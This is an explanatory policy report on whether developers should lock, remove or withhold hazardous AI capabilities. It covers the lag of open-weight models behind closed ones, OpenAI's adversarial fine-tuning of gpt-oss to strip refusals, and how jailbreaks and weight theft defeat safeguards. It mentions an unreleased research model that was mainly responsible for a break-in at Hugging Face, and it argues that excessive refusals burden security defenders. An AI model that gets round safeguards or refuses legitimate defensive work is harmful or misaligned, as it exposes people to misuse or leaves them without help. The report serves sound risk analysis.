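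The protection a deletable module gives depends on when the developer deletes it. A developer that publishes the weights has to delete the module first. The public copy is then much like a model trained on filtered data, with the same weakness to users who supply the missing material in a prompt or train the model further. A developer that hosts the model could instead keep every module on its servers and switch some on only for vetted customers. A jailbreak of the public version then couldn't reach the switched-off modules, though a thief could still take the full set of weights.

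## Choosing between locking, removing and withholding

Locking a hazardous capability behind safeguards leaves it available for legitimate work. Removing it takes it away from honest users too, and withholding the model also deprives them of everything else it can do. Before choosing removal or withholding, a developer needs to know how long a lock would delay misuse.

### The shorter of two times

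A lock stops being useful when somebody breaks it for good. It also stops being useful when attackers can get a comparable capability elsewhere without a lock, so

useful protection = the shorter of (hold time, time until an unlocked substitute appears).

Suppose a company hosts a model that is good at finding software flaws, and its safeguards would hold for 12 months. After six months, another company publishes the weights of an equally skilled model. The safeguards have then delayed access to the capability by six months, and the delay would be the same if they could hold for ten years. But if the safeguards would fail after two months, making them last four would double the delay.

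Nobody knows either date in advance. If each event is equally likely to happen in any month, and the two take H and S months on average, the average protection is

1 ÷ (1/H + 1/S).

With a hold time (H) of 12 months and S at 6 months, the result is 4 months. Doubling the hold time to 24 months raises it only to 4.8 months, and a perfect lock would raise it only to 6.

The formula understates how durable restrictions on hosted models are, because a host can repair a broken safeguard. But nobody can recall a published substitute, so for a well-run host the second limit probably matters more. That limit also applies to removal and withholding, because a developer that removes a skill from its own model, or never releases the model, can't stop attackers from using somebody else's.

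The time until a substitute appears also depends on the attacker. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or a rich criminal group might steal a model's weights, copy its abilities or buy access through intermediaries. Small companies defending their own networks usually can't, and neither can most petty criminals. A restriction may therefore delay the weakest attackers and defenders much longer than it delays a hostile state.

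### How far behind open-weight models are

The best evidence on substitutes concerns computer security. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

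AISI tested models on 70 short tasks that each require specific skills, and on simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In the simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind on long, independent work, though AISI has few simulations and treats their results as weaker evidence.

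Other estimates vary with the subject and the method. The research group Epoch AI has published several, including one for computer security in *Open-weight models*.

| What was compared | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Various tasks, 2024 | Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues | 5 to 22 months |
| Computer security, open-weight models of early to mid-2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Short security tasks, GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 months |
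| Short security tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 5 months |
| Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | AISI | Just under 7 months |
| Computer security | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |

The lag hasn't narrowed on every measure. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag in general capability had grown slightly since October 2025. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

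Shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, British and American government testers had the model attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 exploit development tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average.

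Whether Kimi K3 counts as a substitute therefore depends on the type of harm and the hardware available. It might be good enough for someone who can try many weakly defended networks and needs only one success, but not for someone who needs a working exploit for a modern browser. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so many people who can download it can't run it themselves.

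### Whether biology follows the same pattern

There seems to be no published estimate of open models' lag in biology as careful as AISI's for computer security. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models about four months ahead, but doesn't specify whether that figure is specific to biology.

The older evidence also suggests that open-weight models lag hosted ones only briefly, at least in knowledge. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored within about a point of o3, a hosted model OpenAI had released that April, on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. Accounts differ on which was ahead, probably because OpenAI tested several versions of gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well,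 and that the best models came within five points of the estimate for human experts. Specialised tools show a similar delay. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) records that an open competitor to AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, appeared six months after the original.

Closed models have since improved. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken its virology troubleshooting test. It is unclear how long open-weight models will take to match that score, and matching it wouldn't make them equally useful in a laboratory.

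When open-weight models catch up with closed ones, their safeguards are usually weak even before anyone tampers with them. In SecureBio's comparison, the open-weight model with the best safeguards refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology prompts. SecureBio concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. That is true for capabilities the open-weight models already have, but locking still matters for newer capabilities that only the closed models have.

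If the lag is about the same in both fields, it is worth less in biology, where defences take longer to build.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

OpenAI had to make this kind of decision in 2025, when it planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss. Other developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous prompts. Refusal rates are a poor measure of risk when anyone can remove the refusals, so OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could make gpt-oss do.

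OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also addresses whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with its open-weight model. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Using its own training tools, OpenAI made a version of the model that almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. It also trained versions to be as capable as possible in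 biology and computer security, and compared these with o3, which it had rated below its High capability level, and with three open-weight models that were already public.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In external tests with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's best model at the time. The extra training improved hacking ability little. No version completed a simulated network attack without hints, and neither did o3. Most failures came from problems largely unrelated to security knowledge, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

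OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached High. On most of the biology tests, some public model already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

### What the test can and can't show

This kind of test is much more informative than a refusal rate. OpenAI had better tools and more experience than almost any attacker, so its failure to make gpt-oss highly dangerous is good evidence that few outsiders could have done so at the time.

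The result from Wallace and colleagues doesn't establish an upper limit on what attackers could get from the model. They acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and that their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't try putting back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI could test only the methods it had in 2025, and attackers' methods will improve for as long as the weights are public.

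The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven too, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own. The other models' scores probably understate their worst-case capabilities. This error is on the cautious side, since it makes gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was.

A deeper problem is that marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models already make possible, can be small for each release while the total risk grows. Marginal risk is still worth measuring, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already public. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes seriously dangerous at 80 points on some test, the best public model scores 60, and every developer considers a four-point advance too small to matter. After five such advances the best public model scores 80, and each developer can truthfully say that its release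 added very little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual advance and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

There is little public evidence that later releases had the same test. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that Meta had published its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. They also found no common standard for deciding which models to publish, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

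The government testers who examined Kimi K3 didn't report trying hostile fine-tuning. They had little need to remove its refusals, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits and attacks. But further training can also add skill, as Moonshot's later work on K3.1 Pro showed. Few attackers have Moonshot's resources, but a test of Kimi K3 as released couldn't have shown how much further training could improve its skills.

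### When a lock isn't enough

Whether a developer needs something stronger than a lock depends on what happens after the lock fails. The need is clearest when a developer releases the weights, because it can't reverse the release. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but the copies people already have will keep working. Once the weights are public, the developer can rely only on the model lacking the dangerous knowledge. Removal can work for specialist knowledge of biology if the developer filters the training data and accepts that a determined expert could put some of that knowledge back. It has worked much less well for hacking. A developer that considers its model's hacking skill too dangerous to publish should withhold the weights, though it may still be able to host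 the model.

A lock is also inadequate if a single breach could be catastrophic. Anthropic gives this as a reason for special concern about biology, since the effects of an attack with a virus could spread far beyond the original target. Suppose a model brings its users $2 billion of benefit a year, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that someone gets past its lock and causes $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so releasing the model would be justified only if that chance were below 0.2 percent. These figures are invented, but no test described so far could distinguish a 1 percent annual chance from a 0.2 percent one. Removal would leave a novice with less to find but may not stop an expert who already has the missing papers, while withholding the model would keep it from both.

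Patient attackers are harder to deal with. Someone planning an attack for two years from now loses almost nothing if a lock delays access by four months. Removal prevents them from waiting for the next jailbreak, but neither removal nor withholding by one developer prevents them from waiting for another company's model, so the delay helps only if defenders use the time to prepare.

How much withholding achieves depends largely on whether a substitute is already public. If there is none, attackers who break a lock gain a capability they couldn't get elsewhere. Withholding then delays attackers the most, and it may be the only adequate choice for a skill that developers can't remove cleanly. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Mythos Preview only to selected defenders is consistent with this. Once a comparable model is public, withholding a better one mainly deprives people who would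 have used it for something useful.

Withholding a model from the public doesn't protect anyone from accidents inside the company that built it. Commey cites OpenAI's finding that a research model it had never released was mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards at the time.

### The burden on defenders

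The strongest objection to all these restrictions is that they hinder the people they should protect. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) of Cisco Talos argues that safeguards designed for the general public become a flaw when security teams use the model. Every refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand, which there is no time for during an attack. Attackers, in Bianco's account, avoid this problem because they can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

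The Hugging Face break-in supports the first half of this argument. After commercial models refused to help, the company's staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. As Bianco says, most organisations couldn't have switched so easily. Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much delay they cause.

The second half is less convincing. The criminals in Talos's own study of prompt logs still relied mostly on closed models, even though those models refused some requests. If open-weight models were just as good and posed no extra difficulty, more of them would presumably have switched. Restrictions may hinder attackers less than defenders, but they still hinder attackers.

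Some of the burden on defenders is avoidable. Commey suggests that operators of critical systems keep a vetted model on their own machines for emergencies, or arrange in advance for a provider to loosen its safeguards for identified responders. Either would help defenders without opening the same capability to everyone. A developer's preference is a poor guide to how tightly to restrict access, because restrictions protect its subscription income, while publishing weights can win users and undercut a competitor.

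### Whether defenders can use the time

A head start for selected defenders helps only if they finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Commey gives the probability for a single defender as

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where τ is the length of the head start in years, and μ and λ are the rates at which defenders put protection in place and attackers find a substitute. A rate of 2 means that it takes half a year on average.

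Suppose that attackers need six months on average, roughly the lag in computer security, and that defenders get a six-month head start. If defenders need three months on average, they have a 63 percent chance of finishing in time. If they need a year, the chance is 26 percent. Extending the head start to a year raises these chances only to 67 and 32 percent, so helping slow defenders work faster would achieve much more than giving them more time. These times are invented, and Commey stresses that nobody has measured the real ones.

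Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 percent, permanent restriction in 18.3 percent and publishing with minimal safeguards in 6.8 percent. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, permanent restriction was best in 32.3 percent. The results make a rule that always favours either openness or restriction hard to defend, but they aren't enough to determine which policy a developer should choose.

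Finding a flaw is often quicker than protecting everyone from it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had already published the fixes, but users hadn't yet received the update. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to check flaws found with AI and pass them to the people who can fix them. According to Commey, the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone was fixing them.
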